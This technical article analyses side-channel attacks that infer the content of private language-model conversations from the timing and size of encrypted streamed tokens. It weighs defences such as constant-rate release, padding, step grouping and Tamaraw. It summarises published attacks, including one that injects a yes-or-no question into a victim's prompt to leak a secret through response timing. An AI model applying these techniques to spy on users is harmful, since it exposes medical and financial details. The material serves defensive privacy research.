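| 80 ms | 48 s | 48 s | none | none |

The 20 ms clock ticks more slowly than the model generates easy text but faster than it generates hard text. It delays the easy reply by 4 seconds, and an observer can still tell which reply was which.

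Releasing one token every 40 ms stops the leak of difficulty. Each verification step takes 40 ms and yields at least one token, so after the first token every slot is filled, however many drafted tokens the large model rejects. Both replies end after 24 seconds. The observer can divide that time by 40 ms to get the exact length, 600 tokens, but learns nothing about how many drafted tokens were accepted. The length is harder to infer with the faster clock, because difficulty also affects the duration.

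The user loses the whole speed gain, since the reply would also take 24 seconds without speculative decoding. The provider still saves computing capacity, because the processor finishes the easy reply after 8 seconds, when 400 tokens are still in the queue, and the hard one after 16 seconds, when 200 are. It can then start on another request while a much cheaper machine sends out the remaining tokens. Turning speculation off would make the user wait just as long and occupy the processor for all 24 seconds.

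A rate of 25 tokens a second is enough for someone who reads along, since most people read only a few words a second. The delay matters more for a program that needs the complete answer before it can take its next step, because it waits the full 24 seconds.

The 80 ms clock doubles the wait to 48 seconds and, on the idealised server, hides no more than the 40 ms clock does. Its only advantage is that it leaves room for steps that take longer than 40 ms, as some will on a real server when many requests arrive together or a prompt is long.

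### How close to the worst case the clock must be

A provider could shorten the delay by setting the clock for typical hard text instead of the worst possible text. With a 30 ms clock, the 600-token reply takes 18 seconds instead of 24. On hard text, the server usually runs out of tokens once or twice near the start, before the queue has filled, and the reply ends a few hundredths of a second late. A short wait before the first release would make these shortages rare.

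This compromise is weak because it depends on a guess about the text. A clock with 33 slots a second is safe for text that the model generates at 37.5 tokens a second, but with text generated at only 28, it repeatedly has no token ready to send. *Speedbumps* (2026) presents a way of writing inputs that make speculative decoding less efficient. Its purpose is to slow the service down, but the same inputs could push a stream below the speed the provider had counted on, so that the time at which the reply ends depends on acceptance again. This would be useful to an attacker who can add text to a victim's prompt and watch the timing, a situation that Carlini and Nasr also considered.

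Only the 40 ms clock is safe against such inputs, because a step yields one token even when the large model rejects the entire draft. For early exit, the equivalent limit is the time a token takes to pass through every layer. A clock at least that slow hides which tokens exited early.

### Token speeds in 2026

The GPT-4o recordings reflect the service as it was in 2024. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists a top speed of 69 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on the DeepLearning.AI site, gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, Artificial Analysis gives 54 tokens a second in one snapshot and 71 in another listing.

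At these speeds a token becomes ready every 14 to 19 ms on average. A 10 ms clock would send 41% to 89% more messages than there are tokens, which is near the lower end of the 2024 estimate. An 80 ms clock would make the services four to six times slower, so a 600-token reply would take 48 seconds instead of 8 to 11.

No single interval suits a whole product range. Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed, or roughly 130 tokens a second. A 10 ms clock would limit that mode to 100 tokens a second, and customers pay for it to avoid waiting. Giving each mode its own clock reveals nothing about the text, provided the customer picks the mode before sending the prompt. The difference between the two GPT-6 Astra measurements also suggests that providers should review the interval over time, since the speed of a service can change by a third.

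Published speeds are averages over many steps, so a provider can't use them to work out how slow the clock has to be. If a model reaches 69 tokens a second with steps that yield 2.5 tokens each, it runs about 28 steps a second, and a fully safe clock would need an interval of at least 36 ms. Outsiders can only guess the individual step times, which the provider knows.

Reasoning models add a long delay before the answer. The speeds above exclude it because Artificial Analysis starts counting only when the first chunk of the response arrives. Its page of measurements for one model, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the time to the first token of the answer at about 3 seconds at the lowest effort setting and 200 seconds at the highest. Some of the variation between replies at one setting presumably reflects the difficulty of the question. An observer can measure the delay if constant-rate release starts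 with the answer. Starting with the request means the server has to send empty messages until the answer begins, which at 40 ms intervals comes to 5,000 messages over 200 seconds.

### Conditions for the clock to work

The calculations so far assume that the observer cannot tell a full message from an empty one. Carlini and Nasr's description does not specify message sizes. If empty messages are shorter, anyone observing the network can identify the empty slots. With a 10 ms clock on the example server, the filled slots in each group of four would then show almost exactly how many tokens each step yielded, and the provider would send the extra traffic without hiding the acceptance pattern.

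Every message must therefore be the same size, large enough for the longest token. Padding each token individually is enough here because each message contains exactly one token, although it did not stop the attack by Wei and colleagues.

The filler must also be encrypted, so that only the user's software can recognise and discard it. Carlini and Nasr found that Claude 3 wrapped each token in an object of about 150 bytes. Sending one object of that size every 10 ms takes 15 kilobytes a second per reply, not counting packet headers, which is far less than a video call. A provider with a million replies in progress would send 15 gigabytes a second.

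The clock must not depend on the work it hides. If the sending program shares a processor with the program that drafts tokens, heavy drafting could delay a tick by a millisecond or two, and the delays might then vary with the text. The same problem arises if the server slows the clock whenever the queue is empty, because an observer can tell from the slowdown that drafting was going badly. A separate machine that only reads from the queue and sends on schedule avoids both problems, though no ordinary computer keeps time perfectly.

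None of these measures hides anything from another tenant on the same hardware.

### Does it stop the attacks completely?

Carlini and Nasr write that a constant output rate will "thwart our attacks completely". They measure the defence's overhead but report no attack on defended traffic. They base the claim on the argument that a constant-rate stream has no timing pattern to learn from.

The argument is sound for some of their attacks. In the test on the ChatGPT website, they used only the first 400 packets of each response and discarded shorter responses, so that the classifier could not rely on response length. Under constant-rate release with equal message sizes, the first 400 messages of every long response have the same sizes and timing, so an attacker restricted to them learns nothing at any release rate.

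A 10 ms clock fails against an attacker who waits for the stream to end. In their experiments with open-source models, Carlini and Nasr requested exactly 150 tokens of output, again to exclude length as a clue. On the example server, 150 easy tokens take 2 seconds and 150 hard ones take 4. The 10 ms clock spaces the messages evenly, but the stream stops after 200 messages for the easy tokens and 400 for the hard ones. Because the output length is fixed, the attacker can infer difficulty from when the stream ends, without a trained classifier. With a 40 ms clock, both streams stop after 6 seconds.

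Very short replies have the same problem. In another of their attacks, the attacker adds a yes-or-no question about a secret number to the victim's prompt, worded so that the small draft model always answers "no". The time until the second token shows whether the large model agreed. With the best wording, this worked 97% of the time. On a fast clock, the observer can no longer see when the second token arrives, but a three-token reply still ends about 30 to 40 ms later if the large model rejected the draft model's first token. On the 40 ms clock, the reply takes three slots either way.

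The claim therefore holds for whole replies only if the clock is slow enough for the worst case, and even then it covers only the part of the signal that comes from speculation. An observer can still see the length of the reply, which is enough for the attack in *Time Will Tell*.

### BuFLO

Web privacy researchers had tested the same idea more severely a decade earlier. Their attacker watches someone load a web page over an encrypted connection and tries to identify the page. Web traffic is a harder case than a language model's reply because it flows in both directions and comes in large bursts. But the researchers ran attacks on the defended traffic and let the attacker use its total length, neither of which Carlini and Nasr did.

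Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012), in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, first tested nine defences with lower overhead, such as padding packets or imitating the packet sizes of another site. They drew groups of 128 pages from an existing set of recordings, trained each classifier on 16 visits per page and tested it on four more. The best classifier still identified the right page at least 80% of the time against each defence. Total time, total data and the size of bursts were enough to do this without the size of individual packets.

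They then designed BuFLO (Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscator) without regard to efficiency. It sends a packet of d bytes every ρ milliseconds for at least τ milliseconds, using dummy data when it has nothing real to send. If the page takes longer than τ, BuFLO continues at the same rate until the page is complete. The table shows four of the eight configurations they simulated. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that reached 97.5% without a defence. Blind guessing would be right 0.8% of the time.

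| Packet size and interval | Minimum duration | Extra data | Added delay | Pages identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bytes, 40 ms | none | 94% | 6.0 s | 27.3% |
| 1,500 bytes, 20 ms | none | 201% | 1.2 s | 24.1% |
| 1,000 bytes, 40 ms | 10 s | 129% | 6.0 s | 14.1% |
| 1,500 bytes, 20 ms | 10 s | 419% | 1.2 s | 5.1% |

Without a minimum duration, the classifier still identified about a quarter of the pages from how long the stream ran, although the fixed rate hid every other detail of the traffic. Doubling the data overhead hardly changed this. Setting a minimum duration made a larger difference, because all pages that finish within 10 seconds then look the same.

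A slow clock can help the attacker. Dyer and colleagues report that the accuracy of a classifier that used only total time rose from 9.9% to 27.3% under the slowest configuration. Limiting the rate stretches the timing differences between pages, so they stand out more from random variation. The 40 ms clock on the example server does the same to differences in reply length. Ten extra easy tokens lengthen an undefended reply by 0.13 seconds on average, which random variation easily hides, but with the clock they lengthen it by exactly 0.4 seconds.

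BuFLO's minimum duration fails if, when it expires, the source is still producing data or has finished but left data in the queue. Both can happen with a language model. With one token released every 40 ms and a minimum of 10 seconds, every reply of up to 250 tokens looks the same. If the processor finishes an easy 300-token reply after 4 seconds, 50 tokens are still in the queue at 10 seconds, and the stream runs until 12 seconds.

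Dyer and colleagues simulated BuFLO with an ideal clock. They noted that fixed intervals are difficult to achieve in practice and impossible for some settings, so their results are more favourable than a real implementation's would be.

### Tamaraw

Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, kept the fixed rate and changed how the stream ends. Their defence, Tamaraw, sends packets in each direction separately until their number reaches the next multiple of L, which was 100 in the main tests. It has no minimum duration. Its packets are 750 bytes, smaller than BuFLO's. It sends one packet every 20 ms from the user and one every 6 ms to the user, because browsers send much less than they receive.

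Cai and colleagues used an ideal attacker instead of a trained classifier. This attacker can distinguish any two pages unless they produce exactly the same traffic. The defence sorts pages into groups with identical traffic, so the attacker can only guess within a group. If 800 equally likely pages form 27 groups, the attacker is right 27 times in 800, or 3.4% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is log2 27, or about 4.8 bits, which is the same logarithm as in the counting bound. Identifying one page out of 800 with certainty would take 9.6 bits.

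| Defence | Extra data | Ideal attacker's success | Groups | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO | 199% | 41.5% | 332 | 8.4 bits |
| Tamaraw | 199% | 3.4% | 27 | 4.8 bits |
| Tamaraw | 687% | 0.4% | 3 | 1.6 bits |

Rounding the length reduced the attacker's success by a factor of twelve for the same amount of extra data. BuFLO looks worse here than in the earlier tests because the ideal attacker can exploit a one-packet difference in total size, and Cai and colleagues loaded each page only once. A page's size varies between visits, which confuses a real classifier. The true risk with BuFLO lies between the two results.

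Rounding adds time as well as data. In a comparison using full-size packets, Tamaraw increased loading times by about 320% and BuFLO by about 330%, so a page took more than four times as long. The 40 ms clock increases the example server's reply time by 200% on easy text and 50% on hard text. Part of the difference arises because the web simulation had to preserve the order of requests and responses, so a packet from the browser sometimes had to wait for one from the server even when a slot was free. A language model's reply has no such dependencies because it flows in one direction. The server can also detect directly when the reply is complete, whereas a proxy that relays web pages can detect the end of a page only indirectly, from a run of dummy packets.

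On the example server, Tamaraw's rule would let a stream end only at multiples of 100 tokens, or every 4 seconds with the 40 ms clock. Replies of up to 4,096 tokens would have 41 possible lengths, which caps the leak at 5.4 bits instead of 12. The server would add about 50 empty messages to an average reply. Other ways of rounding, such as the seven lengths considered earlier, lower the cap further but add more empty messages.

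Cai and colleagues also calculated the least data any defence needs for a given level of security. They sorted the pages by size, divided the list into groups and padded each page to the size of the largest in its group, choosing the groups to minimise the total. At the 3.4% level, Tamaraw's overhead was 31 times this minimum. Much of that overhead presumably went into filling empty slots during loading, since the minimum accounts only for total size. A language model server with a clock set for the worst case has no empty slots before the end of the reply, so its filler should come much closer to the minimum. The provider could also choose the groups from its own record of reply lengths.

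### How Tamaraw has held up

Attacks have improved a great deal since 2014, and most defences from that period have failed. In *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025), the strongest published attacks identify 96.6% of pages protected by a defence that fills idle periods with dummy packets, and 67.4% of those protected by one that regularises only part of the traffic. They identify 25.3% under Tamaraw, the lowest figure in the table, and Khajavi and Wang write that nobody has broken Tamaraw. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 3.4%, because the 2014 tests used different recordings, but it does show that the result depends on which pages the attacker has to choose from.

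Tamaraw's guarantee is an average over all pages, and a page with an unusual length gets less protection than the average suggests. If no other page shares its rounded length, the attacker identifies it every time. Even a large group of recordings with the same rounded length may offer little protection. Khajavi and Wang point out that the attacker's best guess is the most common page in the group, so protection depends on that page's share of the group rather than the number of recordings. A hospital chatbot would have the same problem if 90% of the replies that end at 800 tokens concerned one diagnosis.

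Khajavi and Wang also tried to reduce the overhead with a version called Adaptive Tamaraw. It starts every page at a conservative rate, then switches to a rate with less overhead once a classifier has identified which group of similar traffic patterns the page belongs to. Each group has its own rate and contains at least k patterns from several websites, so an observer who recognises the new rate still can't tell which site it is. All pages in a group switch at the same moment, since the time of the switch would otherwise be another clue. With the settings that favoured low overhead most, this version reduced total overhead by up to 99 percentage points compared with the original. With the most private settings, it kept the upper bound on any attacker's accuracy below 30%.

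The same idea could be applied to language models. A server that recognised easy text could switch from a 40 ms clock to a 20 ms one and halve the user's wait, but the change of rate would reveal that the text is easy. In web browsing this kind of leak is tolerable because many unrelated sites share a group. For a language model it would be tolerable only if the easy group contained a good mixture of sensitive and harmless topics. Carlini and Nasr's experiments separated medical from programming conversations by timing alone, which suggests that difficulty and topic are too closely related for that.

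## Laboratory attacks on padded and aggregated streams

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, first posted in November 2024 and since revised, Wei and colleagues attacked defended language model traffic, which Carlini and Nasr had not done. They ran speculative decoding on their own servers, padded or grouped the output, and counted how often a classifier still identified the user's question.

### How the test works

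The server sends one packet per verification step, and the observer tries to identify from the packet sizes which of 50 questions about diseases, such as "What causes Stroke?", a user asked. Before the attack, the observer asks each question 20 or 30 times and trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the recorded packet sizes. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

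Wei and colleagues tested four kinds of speculative decoding. LADE is lookahead decoding, and REST retrieves its drafts from a stored collection of earlier conversations. In BiLD, a large model checks drafts written by a small one. EAGLE drafts with a small network that takes the large model's internal state as input. They ran EAGLE on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models.

Accuracy depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At 0.3, the classifier identified the question 100% of the time for REST, 95.2% for BiLD, 91.6% for LADE and 77.6% for EAGLE. At 1.0, REST hardly changed (99.6%), but BiLD fell to 63.6%, LADE to 61.2% and EAGLE to 24%. More randomness makes two answers to the same question less alike, so the old recordings match new answers less closely.

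The defence tests use a temperature of 0.8, where the attack on most schemes is already weaker than at 0.3, so the same defences would presumably leave more of the signal at 0.3. The tests also cover only LADE, REST and BiLD, and omit EAGLE, the one scheme that Wei and colleagues ran on production software.

The test has three versions. In the first, the questions vary in form, and the classifier has seen each one before. In the second, every question reads "What are the symptoms of …?", so only the disease differs. In the third, the classifier trains on the questions from the first version but must recognise reworded ones, such as "What leads to cardiogenic shock?".

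The attack also works when the observer doesn't have the list of questions. Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on 50 common diseases suggested by GPT-4o and counted a guess as right if the disease it named had similar symptoms to the true one. The classifier was right 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random matching. An attack on 50 insurance questions also worked, though with LADE it worked less well than on the medical questions.

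### Grouping several steps into one message

The first defence holds tokens back and sends the output of several verification steps in one message. McDonald and Bar Or simulated this grouping on recorded traffic from commercial services, while Wei and colleagues controlled the server. The table shows the classifier's accuracy by the number of steps in each message.

| Scheme and questions | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
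|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE, varied | 65.6% | 53.2% | 40% | 24.4% | 10.8% |
| LADE, symptoms only | 64.8% | 45.2% | 28.8% | 16.4% | 9.2% |
| LADE, reworded | 13.6% | 13.2% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| REST, varied | 100% | 96.8% | 89.2% | 80.4% | 52% |
| REST, symptoms only | 100% | 97.6% | 92.8% | 75.6% | 52% |
| REST, reworded | 40% | 33.2% | 28.8% | 20.4% | 17.6% |
| BiLD, varied | 49.2% | 34% | 30% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
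| BiLD, symptoms only | 75.2% | 57.6% | 41.6% | 30% | 16.8% |
| BiLD, reworded | 20.4% | 15.6% | 10% | 10% | 4% |

Wei and colleagues summarise this as a fall to 9.2% for LADE, 52% for REST and 11.2% for BiLD, and call grouping an effective mitigation. These are the lowest figures for each scheme in tests where the attacker knows the questions. For BiLD, the figure for the symptom questions is higher, at 16.8%.

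Small groups achieve little. Sending every three steps together leaves REST almost untouched and more than two-thirds of the accuracy against LADE and BiLD.

Grouping steps delays the text, an effect the paper describes but does not measure. With groups of 20 steps on the example server, the first words appear after 0.8 seconds instead of 0.04, and the average token waits 0.38 seconds. The reply still finishes at the same time, and the server sends fewer packets. Text that arrives in blocks every 0.8 seconds is tolerable in a chat window but not in a voice assistant that has to start speaking at once.

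Wei and colleagues say the attack on REST is strong because REST's acceptance pattern is more stable than those of the other schemes. Another of their experiments, which padded every token to the same size so that only the token counts remained visible, casts doubt on this. If the acceptance pattern were what identified REST's answers, the attack on REST should have kept the most accuracy, but it kept the least. On the varied questions at temperature 0.8, accuracy was 10.8% for REST, 27.6% for LADE and 30.4% for BiLD.

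Much of the information that identified REST's answers therefore probably came from the lengths of the words. Grouping 20 steps still reveals the words' total size in bytes, which would explain why it works so badly for REST. Padding individual tokens reduced the attack's accuracy on REST far more than grouping 20 steps did, while for LADE and BiLD grouping reduced it more. Padding the tokens and then grouping them might work better than either defence alone, but Wei and colleagues do not report that combination.

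### From accuracy to bits

Wei and colleagues report accuracies but not leakage in bits. The min-entropy leakage values in the next table are calculated from those accuracies, assuming that all 50 questions are equally likely. The maximum is then 5.64 bits.

| Scheme and questions | Accuracy, 1 step | Leakage, 1 step | Accuracy, 20 steps | Leakage, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE, symptoms only | 64.8% | 5.0 bits | 9.2% | 2.2 bits |
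| REST, varied | 100% | 5.6 bits | 52% | 4.7 bits |
| BiLD, varied | 49.2% | 4.6 bits | 11.2% | 2.5 bits |
| BiLD, symptoms only | 75.2% | 5.2 bits | 16.8% | 3.1 bits |

Grouping seems less effective when leakage is measured in bits. With REST, the classifier is right half the time, as if it had narrowed the 50 diseases down to two. With BiLD and the varied questions, accuracy drops by more than three-quarters but leakage drops by less than half, and the observer still does as well as someone guessing among nine diseases. Even the lowest accuracy, 9.2%, is equivalent to guessing among eleven.

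These values are lower bounds, because a better classifier could only raise them. In the undefended tests, across temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, the random forest identified 61% to 92% of the questions with LADE, while a neural network identified only 10% to 22%, apparently because it had too few recordings to learn from. Using only the neural network would have given a leak estimate of 3.5 bits at most, instead of 5.5.

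The list of 50 questions also limits what the test can detect. An attack that is always right scores 5.64 bits, even if it could have picked the question out of thousands. Wei and colleagues varied the number of diseases from 5 to 50, and accuracy with REST stayed at 99.5% or higher, so the test did not find the attack's limit. With LADE, accuracy fell from 92% on 5 diseases to 68% on 50, but the leak grew from 2.2 to 5.1 bits because being right 68% of the time is much harder with 50 candidates.

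Sampling error affects the low results most. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 test recordings, or five per question. If so, 9.2% means 23 correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval is about 5.6% to 12.8%, which corresponds to 1.5 to 2.7 bits. The margin for REST's 52% is about 6 percentage points either way, which hardly changes the number of bits.

### Random and fixed padding

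The second defence adds bytes to each packet. Wei and colleagues tried random padding, which adds a new random number of bytes, from zero up to a maximum, to each packet, and fixed padding, which makes every packet 1,024 bytes long. The table covers the varied questions at temperature 0.8. The figure in brackets is the size of the padded packets relative to the originals.

| Padding | LADE | REST | BiLD |
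|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Random, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% (1.5×) | 90.4% (1.9×) | 26.8% (1.7×) |
| Random, up to 12 bytes | 13.6% (2×) | 75.6% (2.8×) | 11.6% (2.3×) |
| Random, up to 24 bytes | 8.4% (3.1×) | 48% (4.6×) | 5.2% (3.6×) |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% (5.1×) | 27.2% (8.2×) | 4.8% (6.3×) |
| Fixed, 1,024 bytes | 3.2% (about 230×) | 2% (about 230×) | 2% (about 230×) |

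Random padding of up to 48 bytes reduces attack accuracy against LADE and BiLD to near chance. Accuracy against REST remains 27.2%, or 34.4% on the symptom questions, which still amounts to 3.8 to 4.1 bits of leakage.

Random padding also hides an answer's total length poorly. Over 100 packets, padding of up to 48 bytes per packet adds 2,400 bytes, give or take about 140. An observer who subtracts 2,400 can estimate the answer's length to within about 30 tokens, at four or five bytes a token.

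Fixed padding reduces accuracy to about chance, and Wei and colleagues conclude that it completely mitigates the side channel. It does hide packet sizes, but the number of packets still varies. A 300-token reply on the example server can take 60 to 300 steps, so the count could leak up to 7.9 bits. In all three versions of the test, accuracy for REST and BiLD is exactly 2%, which is what a classifier scores if it always gives the same answer. The classifier's input therefore seems not to have varied, and an observer who also counted packets would probably do better.

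### What the factor of 230 counts

The factor of 230 overstates how much the packets grow, because it evidently counts only the text. It compares 1,024 bytes with an average packet of 4.5 bytes, about the length of one short word. A real packet also carries addresses, sequence numbers and encryption data, which take up at least 62 bytes with TLS 1.3 and IPv4. Including those on both sides, the packet grows from about 66 bytes to 1,086, a factor of about 16.

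With the 150-byte wrapper that Carlini and Nasr found around Claude 3's tokens, the undefended packet is about 216 bytes. If the wrapper fits inside the 1,024 bytes, padding makes the packet only five times as large. At 25 steps a second, each padded reply uses about 27 kilobytes a second, which few users would notice.

The 1,024-byte packet size is also larger than the example server needs. Wei and colleagues chose it to allow 8 bytes for each token, because some recent systems can produce up to 128 tokens in one step. The example server never produces more than five, which would need 40 bytes, or about nine times the average text in the experiments. That is only slightly more than the 8.2 times overhead of random padding of up to 48 bytes with REST. Random padding left 27% of the questions identifiable, whereas packets of one size reveal nothing about their contents. However, some tokens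 are longer than 8 bytes, so the text from a few steps would not fit in 40 bytes.

Neither kind of padding hides anything from the customer who receives the answer, because the customer's software removes the padding. This matters if the drafts come from confidential data. With REST, drafted tokens that the large model accepts must exist in the stored conversations, and a customer who can see which tokens arrived together can collect them. In three hours, Wei and colleagues extracted 200,000 distinct sequences from a store of 120,000 conversations. They recommend storing only public data and removing names and other personal details.

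### Packet splitting with carry-over

Wei and colleagues propose, but do not test, packet splitting, which lets the provider use a fixed packet size smaller than the largest possible output of a step. If a step produces more text than fits, the server fills the packet and carries the rest over to the next one. If a step produces less, the server adds any text left over from earlier steps and pads any remaining space.

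The next table shows the overhead this would add on the example server for a 300-token reply, if every token were padded to the same length and one packet left after each 40 ms step. Data is measured relative to 300 padded tokens.

| Tokens per packet | Easy reply ends | Hard reply ends | Data, easy | Data, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 s | 8 s | 1.7× | 3.3× |
| 4 | 4 s | 8 s | 1.3× | 2.7× |
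| 2 | 6 s | 8 s | 1.0× | 1.3× |
| 1 | 12 s | 12 s | 1.0× | 1.0× |

If each packet holds five tokens, none carry over, and splitting is the same as fixed padding. Four-token packets save a fifth of the data and delay the average token on easy text by only about 8 ms, since a step that yields five tokens carries over only one. With two-token packets, tokens from easy text queue, and the easy reply takes 6 seconds instead of 4. The hard reply is hardly affected, so the gap in duration between the two replies shrinks from 4 seconds to 2. With one token per packet, splitting becomes constant-rate release with a 40 ms clock, and the gap disappears.

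A provider can therefore move gradually from padding, which sends extra data, to constant-rate release, which delays the reply. Sending two tokens per packet is an attractive compromise between the two, but an observer who knows the reply's length can still tell a 6-second reply from an 8-second one. In every row, the server must also keep sending full-sized packets until the queue is empty. If it sent the leftovers in one large packet, that packet's size would reveal how much had accumulated.

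### Packet sizes against arrival times

Wei and colleagues also compared the timing and packet-size signals directly. They ran Llama 3 8B with EAGLE on a rented cloud processor more than 1,500 miles from the client. To reproduce the conditions of the timing attack by Carlini and Nasr, they changed vLLM so that it sent each token in its own packet, even when one step produced several. The timing attack used the gaps between packets. To recover the output of each step, the size attack added up the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 ms of one another.

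| Temperature | Packet sizes | Arrival times | Arrival times, simulated load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.6% | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 65.6% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 24.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% |

Network delays alter arrival times but not sizes. The last column is weaker evidence than the other two because the load was simulated. Wei and colleagues drew each step's duration from a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve in which a few steps take very long. They expected real load to make new recordings differ from the ones used to train the classifier. An attacker who recorded the training data while the server was busy might do better than 6.4%. The size attack scored the same with and without simulated load, since the simulation changed only the timing.

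Identifying the right query among 50 from timing with 14.4% accuracy reveals at least 2.8 bits. Carlini and Nasr used timing to tell two queries apart with a success rate near 100%, but even a perfect choice between two equally likely queries reveals only 1 bit. By this measure, the result with the lower accuracy is the larger leak. Sizes leak more than times on this server (at least 5.3 bits at temperature 0.3), but that is no reason to ignore the times.

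A provider that evened out packet timing but not packet sizes would therefore be fixing the smaller problem. Releasing one token at a time would hide which tokens came from the same step, but each packet's size would still reveal the length of a word. Padding the packets alone would help more, although an observer could still get the 2.8 bits from timing.

### When a defence hides only one signal

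A larger experiment points the same way, though it covers streaming in general and does not examine speculative decoding separately. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten open models on their own hardware and sent each model 60 prompts 100 times. The prompts fell into six categories, including code generation, mathematics and summarisation. For each model, they tested whether a random forest could identify the category of prompts that were not in its training data, using only the traffic from the model to the user.

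It was right 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 59.0% when Pouryousef and colleagues removed the packet-size measurements, and to 60.1% when they removed the timing measurements instead. By the same conversion as before, either change reduces the leak only from 2.0 bits to about 1.8, out of a possible 2.6.

Removing measurements from the attacker's data only roughly approximates a defence. The version without packet sizes still included the total number of bytes, which real padding would also have changed. Even so, removing them shows why hiding one signal achieves so little. A long pause followed by a large packet appears in both the times and the sizes, so an observer who loses one still has the other.

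The overlap is even clearer when the secret is which of the ten models is answering, which amounts to at most 3.32 bits. Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that the number of bytes in each burst, an unbroken run of packets in one direction, reveals 3.02 bits alone, and that the gaps between packets reveal 1.68. Together that would be 4.7 bits, which exceeds the 3.32-bit maximum, so at least 1.4 bits of what the gaps reveal must also be in the burst sizes. Consistent with this, removing all the timing measurements from the full set left the classifier's accuracy unchanged at 95.7%.

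The timing of software agents' traffic can reveal their task even without size information. In the same study, teams of two to five agents, all using the same small model, worked on ten kinds of task, such as bug fixing and contract analysis. A classifier identified the kind of task with about 86% accuracy from the complete traffic, and with 54% to 59% accuracy without any measure of packet size or data volume, compared with 10% for guessing. How often the agents called the model and how long they paused between calls were enough for the second result, and padding packets changes neither.

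*NetEcho* (2025) argues that earlier attacks made too little use of the available traffic. It combines several kinds of traffic measurement, uses a reasoning model to interpret them, and reports highly effective attacks even against state-of-the-art defences. A defence that withstands attacks based on packet sizes alone may therefore fail against attacks that combine measurements.

### A stricter test: indistinguishability

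Accuracy over 50 questions is an average, like Tamaraw's guarantee, so it can be low even when the attacker can always identify one of the questions. If a defence makes 49 of the answers look identical and leaves one unmistakable, the attacker's accuracy is only 4%, close to some of the results for fixed padding.

Cryptographers avoid this problem by defining security in terms of pairs of messages. In the usual game, an attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one and must identify which one it was. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing at random, whichever two messages they choose. In *Wiretapping LLMs*, Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) apply an indistinguishability framework to the encrypted traffic of language model services.

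In the natural version of the game for a streamed answer, the attacker sees two prompts and a recording of the packets that answer one of them, and guesses which prompt was answered. The total variation distance between the distributions of recordings for the two prompts limits how often the attacker can be right. A defence fails if an attacker can tell even one pair of prompts apart.

Most of the defences tested so far would fail to hide the difference between an easy and a hard question whose answers are both 300 tokens long. Grouping output by 20 steps reveals the difference through the size of the first message, and fixed padding reveals it through the number of packets. Sending messages of the same size every 40 ms hides it, provided every step finishes within 40 ms.

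The clock fails when the two answers differ in length. The definition for encryption avoids the equivalent problem by requiring both messages to be equally long, because ordinary encryption doesn't hide length. That exemption would be hard to justify for a language model, because the user doesn't choose the length of the answer, and it may depend on what the user wants to keep private. Without the exemption, only a schedule that makes all answers look the same from beginning to end can pass.

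Soleimani and colleagues show that real streaming services are insecure under their security framework. Their attack uses the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to infer the size of each token and whether the server produced it with an optimisation such as speculative decoding. From this, it predicted private attributes of users in medical and financial applications with 71% to 92% accuracy on a vLLM server and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT.

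How much that reveals depends on the attribute. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing for a yes-or-no attribute with evenly split answers, but it corresponds to a leak of 2.3 bits for an attribute with ten equally likely values. The upper end of the range is a serious leak in either case, and the attackers achieved it against a commercial service they did not control.

Soleimani and colleagues also examined defences that hide the two signals to different degrees, and found that better protection either made the stream less interactive or used more bandwidth. The results of Wei and colleagues fit that pattern, since grouping 20 steps only delays the text and padding only adds data.

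## Prototypes that delay responses to a target time

Latency padding hides how long a response took to compute. The server generates the response at full speed, and a separate program holds it until the next allowed release time, measured from when the request was made.

Suppose the example server may send responses only 5 or 10 seconds after the request. The easy 300-token reply, finished after 4 seconds, is sent at 5, and the hard one, finished after 8, is sent at 10, so an observer can still tell them apart. If 10 seconds is the only allowed time, both replies are sent 10 seconds after their requests, which delays the easy one by 6 seconds and the hard one by 2.

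An allowed release time should not coincide with a common finishing time. The easy reply finishes at about 4 seconds, varying randomly by about 0.2 seconds in either direction. If the server allowed release at 4 seconds instead of 5, about half of the easy replies would finish too late and be held until 10 seconds.

Latency padding prevents streaming. The user sees nothing for 10 seconds, whereas under the 40 ms clock the same reply takes 12 seconds but the user can read it as it arrives. Latency padding therefore suits responses that nobody reads as they arrive, such as a classifier's label or an answer to another program. Sending the response in one piece also hides the acceptance pattern, but not the total size, which must be padded separately.

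### An early-exit network with four exits

The trade-off is easiest to see in a network that returns one label per input. If 40% of inputs exit after 10 ms, 30% after 20 ms, 20% after 30 ms and 10% after the full 40 ms, answers take 20 ms on average, half as long as running the whole network.

Suppose also that half of the inputs are of a sensitive kind that is harder for the network to process. The sensitive inputs split 20%, 35%, 30% and 15% across the exits, and the other inputs split 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%.

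| Release times | Average wait | Leak about the input | Sensitive or not: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 40 ms | 0 bits | 50% |
| 30 and 40 ms | 31 ms | 0.47 bits | 55% |
| 20 and 40 ms | 26 ms | 0.88 bits | 65% |
| 10 and 40 ms | 28 ms | 0.97 bits | 70% |
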